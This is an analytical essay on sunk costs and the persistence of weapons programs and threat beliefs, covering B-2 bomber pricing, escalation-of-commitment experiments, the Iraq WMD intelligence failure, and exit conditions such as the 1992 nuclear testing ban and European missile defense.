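In 2017 the Air Force estimated that more F-22s would cost about $260 million each, compared with an average of $350 million for the earlier ones. The estimate was lower partly because it rightly left out development that the country had already paid for. Only future costs and benefits should count, but the B-2 bomber shows that this rule is hard to apply even when nobody disputes it.

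The Air Force designed the B-2 to carry nuclear weapons through Soviet air defenses without showing up on radar. Full-scale development began in 1981, with 132 aircraft planned. Defense Secretary Cheney cut the number to 75 in April 1990 and President Bush cut it to 20 in January 1992, according to GAO's *B-2 Bomber* (1993). The first aircraft was due at its base in December 1993, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

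GAO had already found that nuclear missions could not justify the last five B-2s. The Air Force was now promoting the plane as a way to hit heavily defended targets anywhere in the world with conventional weapons, flying from the United States. An Air Force study gave this new rationale some support. It concluded that 29 bombers, 16 of them B-2s, could have struck 67 of the 85 critical targets that nearly 200 aircraft and a number of cruise missiles hit on the first night of the Gulf War. But the precision weapons needed for this role would not start to arrive until 1996. *Options for Enhancing the Bomber Force* (Mosher 1995), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, described the country's bombers as still poorly equipped for anything except nuclear war.

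### The price of one more B-2

The Air Force put the cost of 20 B-2s at $45.3 billion, including development, spare parts and buildings. That averages nearly $2.3 billion each, but no official ever had to decide whether to pay that much for one more aircraft. According to GAO's February 1993 report *B-2 Bomber*, going from 75 aircraft to 20 saved $19.5 billion, or about $355 million for each aircraft given up. On the same figures, 75 aircraft would have cost about $65 billion, or $860 million each. Bush's cut therefore reduced the total cost by 30 per cent but made the average B-2 more than two and a half times as expensive.

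The cost of extra B-2s also depended on when it was estimated. In May 1991 a supporter gave the House a price for 60 more, in a speech printed as *The Future of Our Strategic Bomber Force* (1991). In 1995 the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, and the Pentagon disagreed about the price of another 20. Northrop later proposed reopening the line to build nine, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-2 and Beyond* reports that even the keenest B-2 supporters on an expert panel rejected this.

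| Year | Extra aircraft | Extra cost | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 60, for a fleet of 75 | $28 billion to $30 billion | About $480 million |
| 1992 | 55, the difference between 75 and 20 | $19.5 billion | About $355 million |
| 1993 | 5, the difference between 15 and 20 | $1.1 billion | About $220 million |
| 1995 | 20, for a fleet of 40 | $15 billion to $25 billion | $750 million to $1.25 billion |
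| 1998 | 9, after reopening the line | $14 billion | About $1.6 billion |

These estimates are not strictly comparable, since they use the dollars of different years and the highest 1995 figure includes decades of operating costs. But the pattern makes sense, because extra aircraft were cheapest while the factory was running and the government had already paid for some of the parts, and became expensive once workers and suppliers had begun to leave.

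Running costs can be misleading in the same way. The Air Force expected each B-2 at a base to cost $34.8 million a year in a fleet of 20 and $45 million in a fleet of 15, because it would have to pay fixed costs of about $400 million a year in either case. The last five aircraft would add only $61.9 million a year, or about $12 million each.

### Stopping at 20 or buying 20 more

According to the Los Angeles Times' *B-2 Making Comeback Bid but Congress May Choke on Cost*, Northrop seemed to have almost no chance of selling the Pentagon more B-2s in 1994, but by 1995 it had a realistic chance of selling 20 for about $15 billion. Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, put the cost at nearly $25 billion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Declines More B-2s* quotes him as saying that Northrop had left out items such as warranties, extra spare parts and a reserve for engineering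 changes.

A supporter could have argued that buying 40 bombers for about $60 billion would lower the average price from $2.3 billion to $1.5 billion. An opponent could have multiplied $2.3 billion by 20 and claimed that the new aircraft would cost $45 billion. Both would have counted development money that the government could not recover. Future spending on 20 more bombers would be $15 billion to $25 billion, all of which the government would save by stopping.

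Unlike sunk costs, cancellation fees belong in the calculation, because the government has not yet paid them. If it has signed contracts, it will owe the contractors something for stopping, which reduces the saving. In 1995 nobody had ordered the second 20 B-2s, so there was nothing to cancel. Had there been $2 billion in fees, the extra cost of going ahead would have fallen to between $13 billion and $23 billion. Fees mattered more in 1993, when the choice was between 15 aircraft and 20 and work on the last five had begun. GAO's *B-2 Costs* (1993) estimated that stopping at 15 would save $1.2 billion, and GAO had warned that the cost of stopping would rise as the work went on.

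The government still had to decide whether 20 more B-2 bombers were worth the money. According to FlightGlobal, Kaminski said that the planned force could handle two regional wars at nearly the same time, and that doubling the stock of "smart" weapons would do more good than the extra bombers and cost at most $13 billion. The government did not buy the extra bombers. The final fleet was 21 aircraft and cost $44.7 billion in total, according to GAO's *B-2 Bomber* (1997).

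### Staw's investment study

Psychologists have tried to measure how often people break the rule. In 1976 Barry Staw gave business students the figures for a struggling company and asked them to put $10 million of research money into one of its two divisions. He then told some that over the next five years their division had recovered while the other declined, and told others the reverse. Finally, he gave them another $20 million to divide between the two as they liked.

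Students whose choice had done badly gave it 64.8 per cent of the new money on average, compared with 46.0 per cent from students whose choice had done well. The tendency to give more to a failing choice was weaker among students who had not made the first decision themselves. This was the founding evidence for escalation of commitment, which is putting more into a failing or unneeded course of action because one has already invested in it or is responsible for it.

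Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, point out that Staw's students were not clearly making a mistake. The figures did not show which division would earn more on the next dollar, so a sensible person could have backed either. Armstrong and colleagues also ran seven comparisons in which 365 students invested in advertising or product design. Across the seven, students put an average of 54 per cent of the money back into their first choice after bad news and 55 per cent after good news.

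Later replications have given Staw's finding only weak support. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 people and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising project. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. His result is therefore a poor basis for any confident claim about generals or ministers.

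### The plane that a rival had already beaten

The better-supported experiment involves a stealth aircraft. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked college students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 per cent complete, another firm began selling a similar plane that was faster and far cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 per cent to finish the project. Another 60 students read that the company had spent nothing so far and that an employee had proposed using its last $1 million of research money to develop such a plane. Only 10 of them approved the proposal.

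The two versions differ in more than past spending, however. In the first, $1 million buys a finished $10 million plane, and in the second it buys a $1 million plane, which may be worse. Arkes and Blumer saw this problem and reran the second version with a price of $10 million, and again 10 out of 60 students said yes. But the remaining cost was then ten times as high as in the first version. A test of past spending alone would offer the second group the same nearly finished plane, with somebody else having paid for the work so far. The flaw probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the rival's plane was better in every version.

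In a field experiment, Arkes and Blumer sold season tickets for a university theatre and gave randomly chosen buyers a discount. Buyers who paid full price used about four tickets in the first half of the season, and those with a discount used a little over three, although all held the same tickets. In the second half, there was no reliable difference.

Arkes and Blumer thought people hate to look wasteful. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman repeated a later study by Arkes on this motive with 659 people. In one scenario, they found the effect at about 60 per cent of its original size. Arkes and Blumer also asked students which of two ski trips they would take if they had paid for both by mistake. About a third chose the more expensive trip over the one they expected to enjoy more, whether or not they had studied economics.

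People who have money in a project also become more hopeful about it. Students who had already spent the $9 million gave the plane a 41 per cent chance of financial success, against 34 per cent from those who had spent nothing. This optimism seems to be mostly a justification for a decision already made, rather than the reason they keep spending. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel (2000) told some students that a reliable marketing department put the chance at 34 per cent. Of those who had already spent the money, 26 of 37 still chose to finish the plane, against 11 of 38 who had spent nothing. In a second experiment, people who estimated the chance of success after deciding gave higher figures than people who estimated it first. If officials behave the same way, an honest forecast may not change their minds, and forecasts made after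 a program is under way deserve more suspicion than earlier ones.

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 results from this literature. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, so when money has already been spent, a typical person is keener to continue than about two-thirds of people are when it hasn't. The radar-plane result, the most famous demonstration, works out at about 1.9 on the same scale, some four times the average. The results varied far more than chance would explain. Some researchers cited by Roth and colleagues think that many experiments confuse sunk costs with the wish to finish something nearly complete. One early study found no effect among people who were familiar with the kind of decision they faced, but training in economics made no reliable difference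 across the whole set.

### Low estimates and late cancellations

Weapons buyers usually start with a price that is too low. By about the end of 2013, the Pentagon expected to pay $391.2 billion for 2,443 F-35 fighters, 68 per cent more than its 2001 projection, which had covered 409 more aircraft, according to a news report reprinted by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research group. The expected cost of each aircraft had roughly doubled. The same report describes the B-2's price of $2.2 billion each as a fourfold increase, but that comparison is less fair because most of the rise came from buying only 20.

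A low first estimate can lead officials to waste money even if they never commit the sunk-cost fallacy. Suppose officials approve a weapon worth $10 billion because they expect it to cost $8 billion. After spending $6 billion, they learn that the total will be $14 billion. Finishing will cost another $8 billion, which is less than the weapon is worth, so they are right to continue. If the estimate rises to $20 billion after they have spent $12 billion, finishing will again cost $8 billion, and they should continue again. Each decision to continue is sound, but the country still loses $10 billion.

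People who want a project can exploit sunk costs. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to start building power stations before opponents noticed, and to have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" by the time they objected. Starting production before testing ends can have a similar effect, even if nobody intends it. The Air Force is spending an estimated $21 billion to modernize the B-52, a bomber that entered service in 1955 with an expected life of 20 years, according to GAO. Air Data News' *Congressional watchdog warns of risks to $21 billion B-52 modernization* reports that the new engines now account for more than $15 billion after their estimated cost rose by over 38 per cent, and that the Air Force plans to start producing them before flight tests are complete. If the tests reveal a fault, repairing it will probably look cheaper than stopping.

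Large programs do sometimes end after heavy spending. The A-12 was a stealth attack aircraft that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing for the Navy. Cheney endorsed it in April 1990, in the same review that cut the planned B-2 fleet to 75. Within months the contractors admitted they were late and would run far over their fixed-price contract. Cheney cancelled the A-12 in January 1991, after the government had paid them more than $2 billion and before the aircraft had flown. The Soviet Union, its intended enemy, still existed. The contractors sued, and the case lasted until 2014.

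According to the theory of escalation of commitment, officials find it hardest to abandon programs they have personally defended. Yet Cheney canceled the A-12 nine months after vouching for it. Most of the program's cost was still unpaid when it overran, and the case for stopping is strongest at that stage because, under the sunk-cost rule, only future costs and benefits count.

Weapons programs seem to be cancelled outright mostly before they reach production, as the A-12 and Midgetman were. In 2004 the Army cancelled its Comanche helicopter, which dated from the 1980s, after spending about $7 billion and building two prototypes. Once production is under way, the government more often buys fewer weapons, as it did with the B-2, the Seawolf and the F-22. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate a cancellation rate. Even a very low rate after production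 begins would not prove that officials continued programs because of sunk costs, since additional weapons are relatively cheap by then.

### Sound reasons that look like the fallacy

The last five B-2s were a good bargain in this sense. By dropping them, the Air Force could have avoided $2.8 billion in spending: $1.1 billion for manufacturing, about $140 million for shelters and spare parts, and $1.55 billion in running costs over 25 years. That was about $560 million per aircraft, a quarter of the average price of a B-2 before running costs. The Defense Department argued that the five would add 45 per cent to the force's capability for 12 per cent more in running costs. It left out the purchase price, but it was at least comparing future costs with future benefits, without counting money already spent.

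Records sometimes show which kind of reasoning people used. For example, Senator Inouye's figure for the cost of cancelling the Seawolf included money already spent.

Preserving skills is another good reason to continue, and the rise in the B-2's price after 1993 shows that losing them is expensive. But a government can often pay to preserve skills without buying more weapons. In 1995 the Pentagon had set aside $125 million to preserve the B-2's production base, less than one per cent of what 20 more bombers would have cost. That sum would not have kept the whole line running for long. Still, if officials insist on buying the full number of weapons and never price a cheaper way to keep the engineers, preserving skills is probably not their main reason.

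Reputation is harder to judge. A government that often cancels programs may have to pay contractors more next time, which is a legitimate cost. An official may also continue a program to protect his own name, which can be sensible for him and bad for the country. James Byrnes suspected the Manhattan Project's scientists of this motive in 1945. To detect it, one can look at what happens when somebody else takes over. Dunegan tested this approach in a working organization and found conditional support for having one person start a project and another review it. Among weapons programs the evidence is mixed. Nixon ended a biological weapons program he had not started, but Clinton bought a third Seawolf submarine even though he had not started that program. A new president also inherits the same service chiefs and program offices, whose reputations are still at stake.

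No such test separates a dislike of waste from the low cost of finishing as reasons to continue a program, so it is hard to say how much sunk costs affect real programs.

An average effect of 0.44, measured mostly in hypothetical decisions by students, is too small to explain why a government would spend tens of billions of dollars on a weapon it had no other reason to want. It could tip a close decision, and weapons programs face one every year. If a dislike of waste raised a program's chance of surviving each annual budget from 80 to 90 per cent, its chance of surviving ten budgets would rise from 11 to 35 per cent. But the government had already spent more on the B-2 than on almost any other weapon when Bush gave up 55 of them at $355 million each, which suggests that sunk costs do not control decisions of that size.

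Past spending may matter more as a public argument than as a private motive. In 1981 Senators Jeremiah Denton of Alabama and James Sasser of Tennessee defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project in their region, by saying that stopping would waste the $1.1 billion already invested. Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that the senators may have had other motives, but find it telling that the senators expected this argument to persuade people.

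## Iraq and the belief in weapons that had already been destroyed

Iraq got rid of its chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s, but American and British leaders went on believing that it had them. They based sanctions, air strikes and finally the invasion of March 2003 on that belief. Unlike the earlier cases, in which a government kept its own weapons program after the enemy's had gone, this one involves governments that kept believing in an enemy's program after it had ended. Persistence is also harder to establish here, because the evidence that the threat had gone was mixed for years.

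### What Iraq destroyed, and what inspectors could confirm

Iraq used poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear program and let inspectors destroy its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq declared part of this arsenal. It secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion.

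Iraq had little proof that it had destroyed its weapons because no inspector watched, and it weakened its case further by giving false accounts. A UN inspectors' briefing held by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes Iraq's claim that 15 special missile warheads reached a site called Nibai on the night of 8 July 1991 and that Iraqi forces destroyed them there the next day. Aerial photographs from that day showed no warheads and no destruction. Iraq also denied having had a biological weapons program until inspectors uncovered it in 1995. Other Iraqi accounts turned out to be correct.

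The inspectors had more success with the nuclear program. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) states that by October 1997 the agency saw no sign that Iraq could still make useful amounts of bomb material, and that by December 1998 no nuclear disarmament issues remained unresolved. The inspectors left Iraq that month, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) found that from 1998 to 2001 American intelligence agencies told Congress that war, inspections and later strikes had destroyed most of Iraq's banned capability.

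In September 2002, while Congress was debating war, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgment by the intelligence agencies. The agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's weapons programs, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. In the declassified *Key Judgments* (2002), they wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including probably 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. They also had high confidence that they were not detecting parts of these programs. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program because it found the evidence inadequate.

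In the classified text, the agencies also admitted that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of the programs. The opening of the public version, CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), omits that sentence. It also replaces "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" with an unqualified statement that Baghdad hid large portions of the programs. Vice President Dick Cheney had already said in August that there was "no doubt" about the weapons.

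### The inspectors return

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 and left on 18 March 2003, the day before the war began. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) counts 731 inspections at 411 sites by the UN commission that looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The IAEA made 237 more at 148 sites. Together, the two agencies visited 115 sites that no inspector had seen before.

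UN inspectors found about 70 missiles that could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, some empty chemical warheads, and at most a litre of a chemical used to make mustard gas, but no mobile weapons laboratories. The IAEA found no revived nuclear program and no evidence that the aluminium tubes Iraq had been buying were for enriching uranium rather than for rockets. It also concluded that documents describing a uranium sale by Niger to Iraq were forgeries.

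Iraq opened sites promptly but did less to explain its past weapons programs. Inspectors asked for private interviews with 54 scientists and got 14 interviews. They left Iraq before they could talk to people who had taken part in destroying anthrax. The United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003) records the last Security Council briefing by Hans Blix, who led the UN inspection commission. He said that a long list of weapons was still unaccounted for, but that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion that something exists" just because it was unaccounted for.

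After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, with about 1,750 staff, visited about 1,200 suspected sites and found a few old, abandoned chemical munitions but no stockpiles. Its head, Charles Duelfer, testified in October 2004 that Iraq's ability to build a nuclear weapon had "decayed" after 1991, though Saddam Hussein had not given up the ambition (The Washington Times, 2004). The following March, the WMD Commission (2005), chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, told President George W. Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

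### Why the belief survived

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), attributes part of the error to what intelligence agencies learned after the 1991 war. They discovered that they had greatly underestimated Iraq's weapons programs, partly because Iraq had hidden them. They were determined not to miss a hidden program again, which made them likely to infer one that did not exist.

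Iraqi officials had given analysts reason for suspicion. They admitted to activities only when confronted with evidence, and moved records out of the back door as inspectors came in at the front. But the analysts came to treat concealment as a fact rather than a hypothesis. One CIA memo said that "years of fruitless searches" by the UN for biological weapons plants showed that the plants were "well hidden". When Saddam agreed to new inspections in 2002, the agencies thought he did so partly because he was sure he could hide everything. After Nixon gave up biological weapons, Soviet officials had explained away the empty American laboratories in much the same way.

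After the inspectors left Iraq in 1998, intelligence agencies relied on unreliable informants instead. An Iraqi code-named Curveball invented a story that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories, and told it to German intelligence. The only American who ever met him came away sceptical. Analysts in Washington read American summaries of German summaries, which described sources so vaguely that the analysts thought more people were reporting than actually were. The CIA section most experienced at spotting fabricators did not start checking Curveball until late 2002.

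Analysts also used older judgments as evidence for new ones without carrying forward the doubts attached to them, a practice the Senate Intelligence Committee called "layering". Jervis describes how one CIA analyst decided almost at once that the aluminium tubes were for uranium centrifuges. His superiors told the White House before other agencies had studied the tubes, and the CIA then found it hard to back down. Analysts of chemical weapons apparently raised their estimates because of Curveball's claims about biological weapons. Jervis defends part of this reasoning because several doubtful reports can together make a good case, but that is true only if the reports are independent, and these relied on one another.

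Duelfer concluded that Saddam wanted sanctions lifted, which required him to show that he had disarmed, but also wanted Iran and his own subjects to suspect that he had not. Jervis finds this bluff hard to understand even in retrospect, because Iran was not about to attack and the fear of Iraqi weapons was no protection against an American invasion. Duelfer's team also found other reasons for some of the suspicious behaviour. Scientists did not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid to tell him.

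Jervis does not think the belief was unreasonable. Saddam had used such weapons, had the money and the scientists to rebuild them, and had no apparent reason to obstruct inspectors if he had nothing to hide. The intelligence services of countries that opposed the war believed it too. In his view, a careful analyst in 2002 would still have concluded that Iraq probably had active programs and some chemical weapons, but with much less certainty, since the evidence fell short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

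He also doubts that political pressure produced the belief. Much of the belief dated from President Clinton's time, and the same agencies withstood heavy pressure to say that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda. But his argument is a weaker excuse for how the intelligence was presented to the public. Herring and Robinson (2014) show that the British government's dossier on Iraq claimed greater capability and certainty than even the mistaken intelligence supported. His argument also covers only the belief as it stood in October 2002, before the inspectors went back.

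### What the empty inspections were worth

An empty search should lower confidence more if it was likely to find something that existed. Suppose an analyst in November 2002 was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had banned stocks or programs, which is odds of 9 to 1. Each site had some chance of exposing them if they existed, and was certain to be empty if they didn't. The odds should therefore be multiplied by the chance that all 411 sites would turn up nothing even though the stocks or programs existed.

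Take a weak assumption first, that each site had one chance in a thousand of exposing them. The chance of missing them 411 times is 0.999 to the power 411, or about 0.66. The odds fall to roughly 6 to 1, and the analyst should still be 86 per cent sure. If each site had one chance in a hundred, the chance of missing every time is 0.99 to the power 411, or about 0.016. The odds are now about 1 to 7 and confidence should drop to 13 per cent. (About 30 per cent of the inspections were for missiles. Leaving out that share of the sites would raise the 13 per cent to about a third and hardly change the 86.)

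Both sums treat each site as a fresh chance of finding weapons, but the analysts did not see it that way. Suppose they thought there was an even chance that Iraq, if it had weapons, had hidden them where no inspector would ever look. Then even if each inspection had a one in a hundred chance of finding weapons hidden anywhere else, confidence that Iraq had weapons would fall only to 82 per cent, and ten thousand more empty sites would leave it there. The analysts would also become 98 per cent sure that any weapons were perfectly hidden. The CIA memo sets out this reasoning, and the arithmetic is sound. The weak point is the assumption of an even chance, which was based on Iraq's conduct in the early 1990s and which nobody had tested since.

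Inspecting sites that the agencies had suggested was a better test. Inspectors found nothing at a supposedly key biological weapons facility, and saw the aluminium tubes being made into rockets. Both findings were reasons to distrust the informants and analysts who had made the agencies 90 per cent sure, although clever hiding might explain the first.

The agencies did not revise their estimate. They had some excuse, since the inspectors had time to follow up only half the British leads. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, still finds it puzzling that they did not reconsider in the last month before the war, when Iraq was finally cooperating. He guesses that by the end of 2002 intelligence officers knew war was coming and stopped looking hard. When one CIA officer questioned the use of Curveball's claims, his boss replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what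 Curveball said or didn't say".

### New reasons for the war

The decision to invade Iraq may not have depended on the belief that it had weapons of mass destruction. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, argues that Bush and his senior officials were determined to change the regime in Iraq from early 2001. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, concludes that intelligence failures cannot be blamed for the invasion. Jervis mostly agrees about Bush, who said he would have gone to war anyway. But Secretary of State Colin Powell, many Democrats and many members of Britain's Labour Party were reluctant, and Jervis doubts they would have supported the war if they had not believed Iraq's arsenals were growing. Without their support, Bush would have found the war harder to launch.

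Once American troops held Iraq, the belief could be tested, and the administration's defenders first said that the weapons would turn up or had gone to Syria. At an October 2004 hearing, Carl Levin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the administration had since moved from talking about weapons to talking about weapons programs, then "WMD-related program activities", and lately Saddam's intentions (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence*, 2005).

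Levin was speaking a month before a presidential election, but the Republican chairman, John Warner, illustrated Levin's point the same afternoon. Warner acknowledged that nobody had found stockpiles, then cited the Survey Group's findings that Saddam intended to resume his programs and could have made mustard gas within three to six months.

Saddam did want to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons, according to the CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), part of Duelfer's report. But as a replacement rationale for the war, his intentions better support continued sanctions and inspections, which can hold back a ruler who has no weapons and is waiting for sanctions to end. Blix told the Security Council that an effective inspection presence would deter Iraq from restarting its weapons programs. The best reply is that neither sanctions nor inspections would have lasted,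 because Iraq had readmitted the inspectors only under threat of invasion, and the United States could not keep an army on Iraq's border indefinitely.

Before the invasion, officials had also argued that overthrowing Saddam would push the region towards democracy, and this later became a main reason for staying. American troops remained until the end of 2011, and for much of that time their stated task was to protect a new elected government and fight insurgents, including an Iraqi branch of al-Qaeda that formed after the invasion. The intelligence agencies had warned beforehand that invading might increase support for terrorists. The occupation thus helped create one of the threats used to justify continuing it. Congress's 2002 authorization for the war stayed in force for more than two decades.

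### Proving that a rival has stopped

Blix held that Iraq had to produce the missing weapons or convincing evidence that they no longer existed. Such evidence was very hard to provide for weapons that Iraq had destroyed in secret. Early in 2003 Iraqi workers dug up fragments of bombs built to carry biological agents. Together with earlier excavations, these accounted for 128 of the 157 bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed. The fragments supported Iraq's account of the bombs but could not show how much agent it had made or destroyed. South Africa could account for its uranium more easily because inspectors could compare the amount it declared with the amount its plant could have produced.

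Jervis argues that more inspections would have come closer to the truth but could never have proved that Iraq had disarmed. A government that demands certainty will therefore never believe that a rival has disarmed. It would be fairer to work out beforehand what an active program would need, and then look for that. Iraq would have needed centrifuge parts other than tubes to enrich uranium, but there was no evidence that it was seeking them. Mobile laboratories handling anthrax would have needed safety equipment, and nobody had seen any.

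The agencies were badly placed to notice when evidence was missing. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers around the world to look for information about Iraqi weapons, but it did not ask them to report when well-placed people had seen nothing. When the Senate committee later asked for this negative evidence, the agencies struggled to supply it because nobody had filed it in a way that let them find it again.

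A rival that has ended its weapons program also needs a reason to prove it. In his 2017 article, Jervis notes that the United States and Britain made no serious effort to assure Saddam that if he disarmed, he would survive and they would lift sanctions, because they thought he never would disarm. Saddam had already disarmed, but being fully open about it would have exposed his weakness to Iran, and Washington had promised him nothing in return.

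Even complete proof that Iraq had destroyed its weapons would not have shown whether it would seek them again. Bush argued afterwards that Saddam would have done so, and that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the risk from such a ruler was too great to accept. Jervis points out that if the danger lies in having a tyrant with a history of aggression in power, "neither spies nor satellites are needed". Finding no weapons would not have removed a threat defined that way.

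## Laws and promises meant to end a program when its threat ends

An exit condition is a stated event, such as a rival giving up a weapon, after which a government is supposed to stop or reconsider a program. A sunset clause is a legal provision that ends a program or power on a set date unless somebody renews it. Congress included neither when it authorized the invasion of Iraq in 2002. Weapons programs seldom have exit conditions, though American leaders have attached them to nuclear tests and missile bases, and the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have made conditional promises about their own work.

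How well such a rule works depends largely on who judges whether the condition holds, who else can check, and what happens if nobody acts. That default determines whether opponents have to win a decision to end the program or supporters have to win one to save it.

### The ban on nuclear tests

By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia was observing the nuclear testing halt that Gorbachev had announced the year before. In June, according to *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*, a record of the vote by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, the House of Representatives voted 237 to 167 to stop American tests for a year unless the president certified that a former Soviet republic had conducted a test.

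In August the Senate voted 68 to 26 for a longer plan by Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban* describes its three stages. Testing would stop for nine months. Over the next three and a quarter years, the government could carry out up to 15 tests to make existing weapons safer and more reliable. After 30 September 1996 it could not test unless the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose union of former Soviet republics, tested first.

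Congress widened this exception before President George H. W. Bush signed the law. The final text, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, bans tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test" after that date, so a test by any other country would trigger the exception. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, the prohibition is then "lifted", with no provision for reinstating it. The text also does not specify who decides whether a test has happened, a task the House had given to the president.

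The Senate had tied American nuclear testing to testing by the rival that had mainly justified it, but the final law lifted the ban if any country tested. India and Pakistan both announced tests in May 1998, so the legal ban lasted less than two years. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

The United States still did not resume nuclear testing. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993, and the government conducted none of the 15 tests the law permitted. In June 1996 Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid proposed allowing tests from that October on certain conditions (Congressional Record, 1996). Reid represented Nevada, where the government had carried out most of its tests. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record, the administration objected that the amendment might derail negotiations for a worldwide ban, and Congress did not change the law. Clinton signed the treaty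 banning tests worldwide that September, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

The weapons laboratories also received large budgets to check old warheads without nuclear tests, using computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. This new work probably did more than the law to keep testing stopped after 1998. But the law had already made not testing the default, so anyone who wanted to resume tests had to persuade a president.

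In October 2025 President Trump said he had directed the Department of War, as his administration calls the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department does the testing, and routinely does so without nuclear explosions. Some people feared a return to explosive tests, while others thought Trump meant missiles. Statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle what he meant. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said the government was not planning nuclear explosions.

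"Equal basis" is a vague condition. North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion since 1998, and its last was in 2017, so on the public record an equal basis meant no explosive tests. It could allow them if another country were testing secretly, as American officials have accused China of doing. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives under the Nevada desert to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA (2026)). The experiment imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a country muffles the explosion by setting off the bomb in a large underground space (Trevithick (2026)). The Trump administration was also pressing China to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites, amid concerns about a new arms race (Atwood and Winkie (2026)).

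Proof of a Chinese test would not change American law, because India's tests already lifted the ban, but it would give a president who wanted to test a much better argument for it.

### Missile defense in Europe

President George W. Bush planned to put ten interceptor missiles in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Long-Range Ballistic Missile Defense in Europe*. His administration said the sites would stop missiles from Iran and other "rogue" states. Russia said they would weaken its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack (The Moscow Times' *US Shelves Missile Defense Plans*). Ten interceptors could have stopped few of Russia's hundreds of missiles, but Russian officials could reasonably ask how many more would follow.

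In Prague in April 2009, President Obama said that if the Iranian threat ended, "the driving force for missile defense construction in Europe will be removed". Until then, he said, the United States would go ahead with a system that was cost-effective and proven. The passage, reproduced in National Review's *In Prague*, describes the threat as Iran's "nuclear and ballistic missile activity". The promise seems to have been partly an offer to Moscow. Global Issues' *EUROPE* (2009) reported that analysts expected Obama to keep the project alive on paper to bargain for Russian help with Iran.

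In September 2009 Obama cancelled Bush's plan and replaced it with smaller interceptors, first on ships and later on land, which suited the shorter-range missiles Iran already had. He named Iran's ballistic missile program as the threat in the White House's *Remarks by the President on Strengthening Missile Defense in Europe* (2009). Defense Secretary Gates spoke of threats "from Iran or others", according to The Moscow Times' *Obama Drops European Missile Plan*. The stated threat had therefore become less specific within six months of the speech, long before anyone could tell whether the condition held.

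In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia and four other powers to limit its nuclear program under inspection, in return for relief from sanctions. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, promptly reminded Washington of what Obama had said in Prague. American officials replied that the missile threat remained because the deal covered Iran's nuclear work but not its missiles. A missile defense base at Deveselu in Romania began operating in May 2016, and work began the next day on another at Redzikowo in Poland, which opened in November 2024.

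The Americans were right about Obama's wording, since he had mentioned missiles as well as nuclear activity, but the Russian complaint was strong in substance. An Iranian missile justified such an expensive defense mainly because it might carry a nuclear warhead, and the deal had made such a warhead much less likely for at least ten years. The Americans could fairly have replied that the main limits on Iran would expire, while a base takes years to build. The Polish base took eight. The deal broke down before those limits expired, when Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

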